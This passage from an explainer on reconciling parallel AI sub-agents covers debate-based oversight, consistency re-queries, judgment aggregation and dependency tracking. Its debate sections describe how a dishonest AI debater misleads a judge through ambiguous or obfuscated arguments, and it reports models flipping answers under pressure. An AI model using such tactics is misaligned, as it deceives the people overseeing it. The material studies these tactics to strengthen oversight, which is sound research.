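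A longer block also has drawbacks. SquidAgent's instructions suggest allowing 6,000 to 9,000 tokens of conventions for tightly connected tasks, and each worker also inherits the planner's conversation. Both make the workers' contexts longer, which reduces an advantage of separate branches. Workers may also overlook some conventions in a long block, as the models in LOCA-bench did with explicit constraints. SquidAgent's cost rule counts the tokens needed to write the block, but not the effect on workers. The inherited conversation can also include a user's mistaken suggestion, which a separate subquestion might have left out.

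A shared assumption can also be wrong. Suppose the organiser expects 80 guests but forgot to say so, and any guess will be 80 with probability 0.9 and 120 otherwise. If three branches guess independently, all three are right 73% of the time, they conflict 27% of the time, and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time. If the parent guesses once for all three, the whole plan is right 90% of the time and wrong 10%. The parent's guess gives a correct plan more often, but when it is wrong the branches still agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

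It is therefore useful for the organiser to check a convention block before any branch starts. They can read its ten lines and change 120 guests to 80 by editing one number. Once the branches have finished, the same correction means getting all three prices again.

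## Can asking again expose branches that rest on different assumptions?

A convention block can't settle choices that nobody foresaw, but an overseer can ask the branches about them afterwards. A consistency re-query is a further question that tests whether several answers rest on the same assumptions. Much of the thinking about such questions concerns dishonest answerers, who leave a choice open on purpose.

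### Counting the number five twice

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI ran debates in which one person defended the right answer to a question, another defended a wrong one, and a judge had to decide which was right. In one of their examples, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If challenged on the lower range, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if challenged on the upper range, 5 and 7. Each subclaim can be defended on its own, but the total counts 5 twice.

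The word "between" leaves open whether the endpoints are included. If they are, both subclaims are true, but the ranges overlap, so we can't add the counts. If the upper range starts just after 5, we can add the counts, but that range contains only one prime.

More generally, the debater relies on a claim with two readings, one that makes the claim true and another that makes it support the conclusion. The debater uses the first reading if the opponent attacks the claim, and the second if the opponent attacks the step from the claim to the conclusion. A debate follows only one path through the argument, so the debater never has to defend both readings.

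This is harder to spot in a real argument. One of the OpenAI debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that water would spill over when the air escaped, because the iceberg's displacement would increase. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, more of it ends up under water, but the air no longer displaces any water. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The honest debater struggled to explain this in the few hundred characters available. The judge couldn't rule against anyone who used an ambiguous phrase, because honest debaters had to use them too.

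### Questioning an earlier copy

The opponent could ask what "between" meant before deciding which subclaim to attack, but a long argument can contain more unclear terms than there is room to define. The OpenAI team therefore added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the later moves, so it can't choose a reading to suit them. With an AI debater, this only requires running the model again on the conversation up to that point. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time unless someone quotes an answer.

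If the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10, the opponent challenges the count for that range, which should be one. If the copy includes 5, the opponent challenges the addition instead. The opponent can also show the judge any inconsistency between different copies' answers, or between those answers and what the debater says later. A debater might refuse to answer, but the opponent can quote the refusal, which will make it hard for the debater to rely on the claim.

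Like the workshop's branches, the copies can't see each other's answers. In the workshop this separation causes the mismatch, but here it helps the opponent, because the copies can't adjust their answers to match.

#### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination lets a judge settle harder questions. Without it, optimal debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the memory-limited class of yes-or-no problems in Hubinger's proof about HCH. It can't go further, because a computer with enough memory for one transcript could work out who wins by trying every possible move in turn. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) restate the result that debate with cross-examination can answer any question in NEXP, if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. NEXP is the class of problems for which a "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially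 long, that a computer can check in exponential time, meaning time that may double with each symbol added to the question. It contains everything in PSPACE, and most theorists expect it to contain more.

Suppose a debater lies about the result of a computation with a trillion steps. Even one snapshot of the computer's memory is too large for the judge to read, so the debater can describe the snapshots vaguely and fill in details as needed. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a fresh copy of the debater for any single bit of any snapshot. If the copies' most common answers are stable, they describe one complete history of the computation, which must contain a wrong step because the result is wrong.

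The opponent can now repeatedly halve the history, each time attacking the half that contains the wrong step. About 40 halvings reduce a trillion steps to one, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the debater then changes those bits to make the step look correct, the opponent asks fresh copies about them and shows the judge the difference.

The copies serve as a proof too long for anyone to write down, but the opponent has to know where in it the error lies. Buhl and colleagues say it remains unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power.

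### A clause and a variable

Complexity theorists had already studied what a verifier can learn by questioning two provers who can't communicate. *AM with Multiple Merlins* (2014) uses a simple example called the clause/variable game. It involves a long list of yes-or-no variables and a long list of clauses. Each clause concerns three of the variables and forbids one of their eight possible combinations. The provers claim to have an assignment, a value for every variable, that satisfies all the clauses. The verifier doesn't read the whole assignment, but plays rounds like this:

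1. The verifier picks a clause at random, and then one of its three variables at random.
2. One prover, the clause prover, sees the clause and gives values for all three variables.
3. The other, the variable prover, sees only the chosen variable and gives its value.
4. The provers pass if the three values satisfy the clause and both provers gave the same value for the chosen variable.

A clause prover working alone could cheat by inventing suitable values for each clause, much as the dishonest debater changed the meaning of "between". The variable prover makes this risky because it doesn't know which clause the verifier picked, so its answers to all the possible questions form one fixed assignment.

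Suppose every assignment breaks at least a fraction e of the clauses. Then with probability at least e, the verifier picks a clause that the variable prover's assignment breaks. The clause prover can satisfy that clause only by giving at least one of its three variables a different value from the variable prover's, and there is at least a 1 in 3 chance that the verifier has asked the variable prover about that variable. The provers are therefore caught with probability at least e/3 in each round. Sharing random numbers beforehand doesn't help them, because the argument applies whatever the numbers are.

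In a very small example, there are three variables and eight clauses, each forbidding a different combination. Any assignment breaks exactly one clause, so e is 1/8 and the verifier catches the provers at least 1 time in 24. If e is 0.1, the chance is at least 1 in 30 per round. A hundred fresh rounds then catch them with probability at least

1 − (29/30)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%.

The provers must answer each round before they see the next. If the verifier sent all hundred questions at once, the provers could make their answers depend on the whole batch, and this calculation would no longer apply.

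The result also depends on a false claim breaking many clauses. If e is only 0.001, the verifier catches the provers about 3% of the time in a hundred rounds and needs about 10,000 rounds to reach 96%. Theorists can rewrite a problem so that any false claim breaks a fixed share of the clauses, but there is no obvious way to do this for a workshop plan. A verifier who picks questions at random could easily miss a single mismatch among a thousand details.

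### Asking honest branches

The workshop's branches have no incentive to mislead the parent, so it can ask them directly about their assumptions. If it asks the venue and catering branches how many guests their prices cover, they should answer 80 and 120, which would reveal the mismatch.

But the parent has to query the branch as it was when it finished, with its working still in its context, whereas cross-examination uses a copy from before the debater's later moves. If the system has kept only the figure of $24,000, a new copy of the model has to guess the headcount behind it. It might answer 80 because the model usually assumes 80, even if this branch used 120. The parent can avoid this by keeping each branch's working, or by having each branch save its assumptions with its answer.

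#### Follow-up questions in PARSER

Some systems already question their branches repeatedly. *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that answers questions about very long documents. It splits a document into chunks of about 4,000 tokens and gives each to a separate sub-agent. A lead agent, which never sees the document, sends a question to all the sub-agents at once. Each replies with a quotation and a short answer, or with "Unknown". The lead agent reads the replies and can then ask a more specific question, for up to 12 rounds.

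In one case, the question was which French ace pilot and adventurer flew L'Oiseau Blanc, an aircraft lost over the Atlantic in 1927. One sub-agent named François Coli, two named both Coli and Charles Nungesser, and one named the artist Jean Metzinger, who painted L'Oiseau bleu. The lead agent dropped Metzinger and asked a further question about each airman. The replies described Nungesser as an ace pilot and adventurer and Coli as a pilot and navigator, so the lead agent chose Nungesser.

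Li and colleagues tested the system on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from different places, with documents of 7,000 to 896,000 tokens. With a small lead model, the system answered 84.6% correctly on average. The best system that read the chunks in order and kept notes, built on the same model, scored 78.9%. On the longest documents, the gap was 12 points. A version with a larger lead model scored 86.8%, compared with 80.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model that read each document whole. But on a second set of questions, those two scored nearly the same, 88.5% and 88.2%.

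These scores don't measure how much following up on conflicts helped, because Li and colleagues didn't test a version of the system that couldn't follow up. Before they trained the small lead model, the system scored 74.4%. Training raised the score by ten points while the sub-agents stayed the same, so the gain came from the lead model asking better questions and making better use of the replies.

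The lead agent doesn't always notice a contradiction. In one case, the question was who Princess Elene of Georgia had married. In the first round, the lead agent learned that she was a daughter of King Heraclius II and the mother of Solomon II of Imereti. When it then asked about her husband, one reply quoted a passage naming Solomon's parents as Prince Archil of Imereti and Helene, a daughter of Heraclius II, which implied the correct answer, Prince Archil. Another reply, from a chunk about a Russian grand duchess named Elena, quoted "Her husband was Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark." The lead agent accepted Prince Nicholas because that reply seemed to answer the question directly.

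The sub-agent had assumed that it had found the right Elena, and the quotation left out whom "her" referred to. A follow-up question about the woman's father would probably have exposed the mistake. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the separation between the agents. The sub-agent lacked the information the lead agent had already gathered, and the lead agent couldn't look at the source of the quotation. Li and colleagues describe such failures as occasional but give no rate.

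PARSER's questions have one right answer, so when two sub-agents disagree, the lead agent can look for evidence about which is wrong. But the workshop's parent couldn't find out from a document whether to plan for 80 guests or 120. Asking again can expose that conflict, but repairing it takes a separate step.

### Would a model give the same answer twice?

Asking a branch again is informative only if a branch whose assumptions haven't changed gives the same answer. Language models often give inconsistent answers when the wording changes. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of questions, each made up of logically related versions of one question, such as a version with a double negative. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent in only 60.3% of the families. GPT-5.4 was equally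 accurate and was consistent in 86.6%. GPT-5.4-mini had much more trouble with changes to the logical form than with simple rephrasing. The older o4-mini, which was trained to reason at length, was consistent in 96.9% of the families.

Newer models may be more consistent, but even a modest error rate matters when there are many branches. If ten honest branches were each consistent 86.6% of the time, at least one would contradict itself in about three runs out of four. A parent can reduce these false alarms by asking every branch the same plain question, without negatives. The parent also shouldn't infer much from a model's success on a different kind of test, because *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that a model can be highly consistent in one category, such as handling small edits to multiple-choice questions, and unstable in another, such as judging examples it had produced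 itself.

Models also change their answers when challenged. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven leading models answered multiple-choice questions, then read an argument for a different option. They changed between 17.5% and 97.3% of their answers, depending on the model. Attributing the argument to the model itself made every model change its answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. So if the parent tells the catering branch that the venue branch assumed 80 guests and asks whether 120 is right, the catering branch may agree to 80 without changing the price. It's safer to ask each branch separately before it sees another branch's answer.

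A vague challenge may reveal nothing. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) examined 127 questions on which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had given unanimous answers. A debate would have improved the result on 17 of them. The researchers challenged each answer once, hoping the model's reaction would identify those 17, but the model changed its answer all 127 times.

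One way to get around a leading question is to ask it under opposite assumptions. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a method that asks a model for reasons on the assumption that a claim is true, and again on the assumption that it is false. If a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it should answer Canberra both times, even when told to assume that the capital is Sydney. A parent could ask the venue branch to explain its price as a quote for 80 guests and then as a quote for 120. If the branch priced a room for 80, its second answer should reject the figure of 120.

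#### Agreeing on the wrong answer

None of these questions will expose a mistake that every branch makes, just as comparing branches can't expose a mistaken convention. In the experiment with Llama, some unanimous answers were wrong.

But cross-examination can work even when the answers are consistent. A debater who consistently says that the upper range excludes 5 has committed to a claim that the judge can check by counting. Similarly, once the answers from all the branches show 80 guests, the organiser can correct the number if necessary.

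### Knowing what to ask

The parent in the workshop has to think to ask about the headcount. In debate, the opponent has a reason to look for the weak point and may know as much as the debater, but an honest parent may have no such help. PARSER's lead agent could see that its sub-agents had named different people, but the workshop's prices don't show any such conflict.

The parent could ask each branch an open question, such as what it assumed that the request didn't specify, and compare the answers. This should find some choices the parent hadn't considered. However, a branch may not realise it made a choice. For example, the venue branch may have assumed the workshop would be on a weekday without ever considering a weekend.

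The parent can also ask each branch about many details chosen at random. *AM with Multiple Merlins* also analyses a version of its game in which the verifier chooses the two provers' questions independently, in batches large enough to overlap by chance, as in the birthday problem. If a plan has 10,000 details and the parent asks two branches about 200 each, the two lists will share four details on average and have about a 2% chance of sharing none. This works well if the branches disagree about many details. If they disagree about only one, that detail will appear on both lists in only about one of every 2,500 attempts. The parent also still needs a list of details to choose from.

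#### Irrelevant questions and lucky guesses

An opponent can also misuse cross-examination. If any difference between two copies' answers counted as a win, a debater could ask a question so obscure that even honest copies would disagree. In the workshop example, two copies of the venue branch might disagree about whether its 80 guests include the speakers. The judge should ignore differences that don't affect the conclusion, so this one would matter only if it changed the price or the size of the room.

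Asking several times also reduces disagreements that arise by chance. Suppose an honest branch has two possible answers and gives its usual one 90% of the time. If the opponent asks two copies of the branch once each, their answers will differ 18% of the time. If the opponent asks each copy nine times and compares their most common answers, those will differ only about 0.2% of the time.

The OpenAI team couldn't copy its human debaters, so it proposed a substitute with two people on each side. One member of each team leaves the room before the debate starts. If a debater suspects that the opponent has changed a definition to suit the argument, the opponent's partner comes back and gives a definition based on the opponent's earlier notes. The challenger's partner then tries to tell which definition came from which person, and a correct guess wins the debate. The team hadn't tested this when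 it published the idea. Debaters could abuse it, because a random guess is right half the time, so anyone with less than an even chance of winning gains by issuing a challenge, even if the opponent has done nothing wrong.

An AI version avoids the guessing because the judge can compare the copies' answers directly. But it may be difficult to train. The OpenAI team noted that cross-examination rewards debaters for being unpredictable to their opponent but consistent with copies of themselves. The team suspected that the resulting game has no stable solution for training to reach.

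### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination forces a debater to commit to one argument, but the opponent still has to find the flaw in it. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, and both sides have run a fast test that shows it isn't. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding it means factoring the number, which may be too hard for both debaters. Questioning earlier copies of the debater won't help, because they will all deny that there is a factor in whichever range the opponent asks about, and their answers will be consistent. The OpenAI researchers called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they found that people could construct such arguments about ordinary physics questions too.

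In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) address the problem by no longer requiring the opponent to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debaters repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

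Suppose 1 of 100 subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and still say that the overall claim is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks will probably be true, in which case the estimate is off by only one percentage point. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, so the prover gains almost nothing from a flaw it can't locate.

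In each round, this protocol checks for consistency by comparing the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by the new estimates for its subclaims. The prover gains by predicting the direction of the difference. In the last round, the prover must answer without any context from the debate. As in cross-examination, this prevents it from adapting its evidence to the path the debate has taken.

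The main limitation is that an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the subclaims. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, up to a sixth of all the studies could be wrong without changing the majority. But an argument that needs all hundred of its steps to be correct is not stable, because the estimator can defeat it by doubting each step slightly. If the prover has no stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. Many whole-task requirements are fragile in this way, since one branch with the wrong headcount can spoil the plan.

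The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions. The bound on the estimator's work grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a step, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes some of these drawbacks but has the same need for stability. The prover says which subclaims are true, and the opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim to examine. Suppose the prover says that two-thirds of published papers support a claim, when no more than half do. At least a sixth of all the papers must then be misreported. That is at least a quarter of the papers said to support the claim, so an opponent who picks one of these at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. If the prover instead says that 50 of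 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could change the result, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

This protocol works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that no protocol that can only question human judges, without using any knowledge of how their judgements fit together, can need substantially fewer checks. Fragile arguments therefore need another kind of check. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs in the computer language Lean, which a machine can verify step by step, and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

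## Can conflicting answers be reconciled after the branches finish?

Asking the workshop's branches about their assumptions would reveal that one had calculated its price for 80 guests and another for 120, but someone would still have to change one of the prices. A reconciliation pass is a step after the branches finish that resolves such conflicts. Whoever runs it, usually the parent, has to find each conflict, choose which answer to change, and redo whatever depended on that answer.

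### From 80 guests to 120

Suppose the parent settles on 120 guests. The venue branch's $24,000 price was for a room for 80, so the branch has to look again and might come back with $31,000. The parent also has to reopen the catering quote, even though it was already for 120 guests, because the larger venue may require its own caterer or have no kitchen. Even if the catering and travel prices stay the same, the total rises from $66,000 to $73,000, which is $13,000 over the limit instead of $6,000. If the parent then asks for a cheaper menu, it reopens the catering a second time.

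Choosing 80 guests would have caused less work. The venue price could stay as it was, and catering at the same price per head would fall to $10,000, for a total of $61,000. The parent would still have to settle the days and cut another $1,000. So which answer the parent changes also determines how much the branches have to redo.

### Voting on each point

If ten branches each assumed a number of guests and eight chose 80, the parent could use the majority's number. This is reasonable for a single number, but voting separately on several connected points can produce answers that contradict each other.

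List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of a court with three judges. The law makes a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and not otherwise. The judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

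Each judge follows the law, but the majority finds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable. This is called the discursive dilemma. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority agrees with each of the three reasons that would together justify the sacrifice, yet all three reject the sacrifice.

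List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. The group's judgements should be complete (it accepts either each claim or its denial), consistent, and deductively closed (it accepts every claim under consideration that follows from those it has accepted). No rule for combining individual judgements can guarantee this while meeting three conditions:

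- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual judgements, provided that each person's own judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and it does so in the same way for every claim.

The case of the three judges shows why. Two find that there was a contract, two find that there was a breach, and two deny liability. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the rule must accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting them is inconsistent, and rejecting them means holding the defendant liable with no contract and no breach.

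A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. Without universal domain, majority voting can produce consistent answers. For instance, it does so if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. But a parent's branches may not line up like this.

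Giving up systematicity is more practical. The court can vote on only the contract and the breach and work out liability from the results, although it will then hold the defendant liable when two judges disagree. Similarly, the workshop's parent can put the headcount and the days to a vote and ask for new prices based on the result, but it should not put the prices to a vote too. Voting also requires enough branches with a view on the same point, and the workshop has only two known headcounts so far, 80 and 120, so the vote would be tied.

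### Changing as little as possible

The parent can choose the complete, consistent set of answers that requires the fewest changes, instead of voting point by point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* applies this method to the three judges. Adopting any one judge's complete view overrides four of the other judges' votes, while finding no contract, no breach and no liability overrides five. The method rules out contradictions, but in this case the three judges' views tie.

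Weights can break such ties. In a weighted MaxSAT problem, each answer and each rule has a weight, and a solver program searches for a consistent set of answers that minimizes the total weight of the answers changed and rules broken. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) used this method to repair a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about animals and plants. In the paper's example, the model is 0.9 confident that a poodle is a dog, and a rule with a weight of 0.8 states that dogs have tails. Suppose the model also denies, with a confidence of 0.6, that a poodle has a tail. Changing either answer or breaking the rule would resolve the conflict, so the solver changes the answer about the tail, which has the lowest weight.

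Kassner and colleagues tested the method on about 12,500 facts, using rules that people had selected from an existing database. The solver raised the model's F1 score, which falls when the model accepts false statements or rejects true ones, from 69.3 to 85.8. The share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. In one case, the model had labelled a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Denying that it was a plant would have broken several other rules, so the solver correctly rejected the claim that it was a vertebrate.

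But the solver also reversed a correct answer, that a rat is not a cat. The model had answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linking answers like these to being a cat together outweighed a strong rule to the contrary. The solver can choose a wrong answer because that answer has many connections to others.

#### A second choice for each question

A later system, ConCoRD, didn't need handwritten rules. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, had a second model estimate whether one answer contradicts or implies another. ConCoRD can also consider several candidate answers to each question. In their example, a model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. The second model detects the contradiction, and the solver switches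 the Afghanistan answer to Kabul, the first model's second choice. If the system had kept only the top answers, it could have detected the contradiction but would have had no replacement for Tbilisi.

ConCoRD raised F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 on BeliefBank's yes-or-no questions. It reached 0.862 with the handwritten rules, so a model's own estimates of which answers conflict can be good enough to use.

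Both results come from much older models. The model in BeliefBank classified "a poodle is a bathroom" as true. Current models make few mistakes like that, although they can still give contradictory answers when a question is reworded. Some later planning systems keep the spare candidates but merge them with a language model instead of a solver.

The workshop's parent would need to make two changes before it could use least-cost repair. First, it would need different weights. BeliefBank's weights measure how likely an answer is to be true, but neither 80 nor 120 guests is true until the organiser decides. The parent could instead weight each answer by the work needed to redo its branch and by any preference the organiser has. Second, it would have to add the budget as a separate rule, because ConCoRD compares answers in pairs and no two of the workshop's prices add up to more than $60,000.

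### Handing the answers to one editor

The simplest method is to have one person or model rewrite the plan using all the answers. An editor with consistent views will produce a consistent plan, and can also fix differences in style that would be hard to cover with rules. List and Pettit call this the authority strategy, and it gives up anonymity because one member's judgements become the group's. Later theorems suggest that this strategy is hard to avoid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that if the claims are connected closely enough, only a dictatorship can always give complete and consistent results while deciding each claim separately and respecting unanimous judgements.

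However, an editor can hide a conflict without resolving it. It might write, "The venue has comfortable seating for the whole group, and lunch is included for all attendees." This sentence reads well but omits the numbers 80 and 120, so a later check has nothing to compare. Or the editor might change 80 to 120 in the paragraph about the venue and leave the price at $24,000. Either plan would be harder to correct than the original answers, where the conflict was visible.

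The parent can reduce this risk by keeping the original answers and having the editor list every assumption it changed and every figure those changes affect. List and Pettit suggest that a group could let its members appeal against the authority's decisions. Similarly, the parent could show each branch the edited plan and ask whether its part still works. The venue branch could then object that $24,000 doesn't pay for 120 seats.

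### Keeping track of what depends on what

Once the parent has chosen 120 guests, it must determine which answers to redo. Redoing everything is safe but wasteful, and redoing only the venue may miss the effect on the catering. AI researchers have studied this problem for decades under the name "truth maintenance".

The method that de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, introduced is to label each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that support it. Part of the workshop plan would look like this:

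| Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Venue costs $24,000 | 80 guests, weekdays |
| Catering costs $15,000 | 120 guests |
| Travel costs $27,000 | Weekend |
| Total is $66,000 | 80 guests, 120 guests, weekdays, weekend |

The system also keeps a list of "nogoods", sets of assumptions that can't hold together. One pairs 80 guests with 120 guests, and another pairs weekdays with a weekend. The total depends on both pairs, so the system rejects it, but each of the three prices remains valid under its own assumptions. Earlier truth maintenance systems required everything they currently accepted to be consistent. De Kleer's can keep several incompatible possibilities at once, so if the parent tries 120 guests and then returns to 80, it can reuse the old venue price.

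Reusing results in this way can save a lot of work. De Kleer describes a small puzzle with three yes-or-no choices. Testing every combination separately takes 24 slow calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which undoes the most recent choice whenever it reaches a contradiction, takes 14. Eight of those 14 are still unnecessary because they repeat earlier work or follow from changing a choice that had nothing to do with the contradiction.

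A label will be incomplete if the report it comes from leaves out an assumption. For example, if the venue branch returns a price without mentioning that it assumed 80 guests, the system will accept the total.

#### Marking answers as stale

Ought proposed a version of dependency tracking for trees of questions. Normally a worker's notes become final once the worker sends an answer to the parent. Here, each workspace stays open, and other workers can keep improving it. When someone changes an answer, the system passes the change to the parent and marks the parent's workspace as stale, meaning another worker has to look at it again. When someone changes the wording of a subquestion, the system marks the workspace below it as stale.

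In the workshop, the parent would change the venue question to ask about 120 guests. This would make the venue workspace stale, and the new price would then make the root stale, so a worker would recalculate the total. But these markers spread only up and down the tree. If the catering branch had assumed that the venue has a kitchen, a change of venue wouldn't mark the catering quote as stale until the root worker noticed the connection and edited the catering question.

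#### How detailed should the records be?

*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) describes researchers' attempts to track dependencies in software agents that divide tasks into subtasks. One agent flew a simulated fighter aircraft. It counted the friendly and enemy planes, found that its side was outnumbered, and chose a defensive attack. If an enemy plane then fled, the agent would keep acting on the outdated count because nothing linked the stored number to the planes.

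One solution was to record the reasons for every assumption in every subtask. In a flight simulator, this took at least twice as long as the original system, and the records kept growing. The researchers abandoned it. For each subtask, Wray and Laird instead kept one list of everything outside it that its assumptions relied on. When anything on the list changed, the agent discarded the whole subtask and restarted it if it was still needed.

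This repeats some work. In their tests on 981 block-stacking problems, the average number of decisions rose from 87 to 141, but the average computing time fell slightly, from 413 to 392 milliseconds. Repeating a branch run by a language model takes far more computation than repeating one of these subtasks. But it is hard to tell which sentences in a model's working relied on the number 80, so a parent may have to rerun the whole branch anyway.

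Discarding a branch's answer doesn't always undo its work. Wray and Laird mention a cook who has to rush a child to hospital and should turn off the stove before leaving. If the venue branch has already paid a deposit on the smaller room, deleting its answer won't recover the money, so the parent needs a record of the deposit before it chooses which answer to keep.

### Does repair ever finish?

Repeated repair can fail to resolve a conflict when the branches revise at the same time. Suppose the parent tells the venue branch that the catering branch assumed 120 guests, tells the catering branch that the venue branch assumed 80, and asks both to fix the mismatch. If each adopts the other's number, the venue is now for 120 and the catering for 80, and the same instruction will swap them back in the next round. Having the branches take turns solves this, because the second branch will already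 match when its turn comes.

Other cycles have no such solution. Suppose the parent invites 40 more people whenever the plan is under budget and removes them whenever it is over. If the plan is under budget with 80 guests, at $55,000, and over budget with 120, at $65,000, neither number satisfies both rules. The parent will keep adding and removing the same 40 people until someone changes a rule or allows a number in between.

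Repair is certain to stop if every change reduces the total weight of the broken requirements, because the plan can never return to an earlier state and the number of possible combinations of answers is finite. But it may stop too soon. Suppose the venue and the catering are both for 120 guests and the plan is over budget. If a mismatch counts as worse than an overrun, the parent won't cut just one branch to 80, even though cutting both would bring the plan within budget. A MaxSAT solver avoids this because it can change several answers together.

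A solver chooses from a fixed list of answers, whereas a branch that starts again writes a new one, which may contain new implicit choices. The second venue quote might be for 120 guests, as the parent asked, but also for a Saturday. If each repair creates r new conflicts on average, and r is less than 1, then each original conflict leads to an average of

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

repairs. That is 2 repairs when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the expected number has no limit. The result depends less on how many conflicts there were at the start than on how closely the branches are connected, and on how many of the settled choices the parent repeats when it asks a branch to start again.

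Ought left open how to decide which stale workspace a worker should edit next. It thought that repeatedly going through all of them might be enough to reach good answers eventually, but noted that more steps create more chances for error. A parent can limit the number of rounds and keep the best plan found so far, in case a later repair makes things worse.

### Several proposals from each branch

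Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge*, tested a complete system of this kind on travel planning. It divides a trip into transport, accommodation, attractions and meals, and a separate agent plans each part without seeing the others. The system then works as follows:

1. Each agent writes several plans for its part. Its instructions are to spend as little as necessary and leave as much of the budget as possible for the others.
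2. A program checks each plan against the requirements for that part. If a plan fails, the agent revises it using the results of the check.
3. A merging agent combines transport with attractions, then adds accommodation, and finally meals. It tries every combination of the agents' proposals.
4. The program checks the merged plans, and the merging agent revises those that fail. The system returns a plan that passes every check or, if there isn't one, the plan that meets the most requirements.

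The system allows at most ten revisions. With Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, 58.9% of the final plans met every requirement on a travel-planning benchmark, compared with 2.8% when the same model wrote the whole plan in one go. A fairer comparison is with a system that also wrote the whole plan at once but revised it using the same checks, which reached 36.7%. With DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, the divided system scored 76.7% and the system that revised whole plans scored 57.8%.

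Lu and colleagues also removed one component at a time from the version with the smaller model:

| Version | Plans meeting every requirement |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 58.9% |
| No instruction to leave budget for the others | 49.4% |
| Merging only each agent's first proposal | 46.1% |
| No checking and revising | 20.0% |

Checking and revising made the largest difference. However, Lu and colleagues adapted the checks from the benchmark's grading code, so the system could test its plans against nearly the same criteria used to score them. A real organiser rarely has a program that can check whether a workshop plan is acceptable. The requests also included the number of travellers, the dates and the budget, so the agents never had to guess a headcount. The experiment is therefore better evidence about meeting a shared budget than about reconciling hidden assumptions.

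#### Why spare proposals help

The workshop example shows why merging became harder when each agent's first proposal was the only one available. In the earlier budget example, the branches had already agreed on the guests and days, and each had a more expensive option and a cheaper one. If each branch returns only its more expensive option, the total is $66,000, and the parent has to ask for something cheaper. If each returns both options, there are eight combinations, six of which cost $60,000 or less. The parent can then add up the prices and find the best plan, which downgrades only travel, without asking the branches again.

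Extra proposals also make it more likely that the branches share an assumption. If three branches are each equally likely to assume 80 or 120 guests and each returns one proposal, they all agree 25% of the time. If each returns two proposals and chooses the number independently each time, there is a 72% chance that at least one number appears in all three branches. If the parent asks every branch for one price for 80 guests and another for 120, a match is certain. Two venues that both hold 80 people would give the parent a choice of rooms but wouldn't help it match a caterer who had planned for 120.

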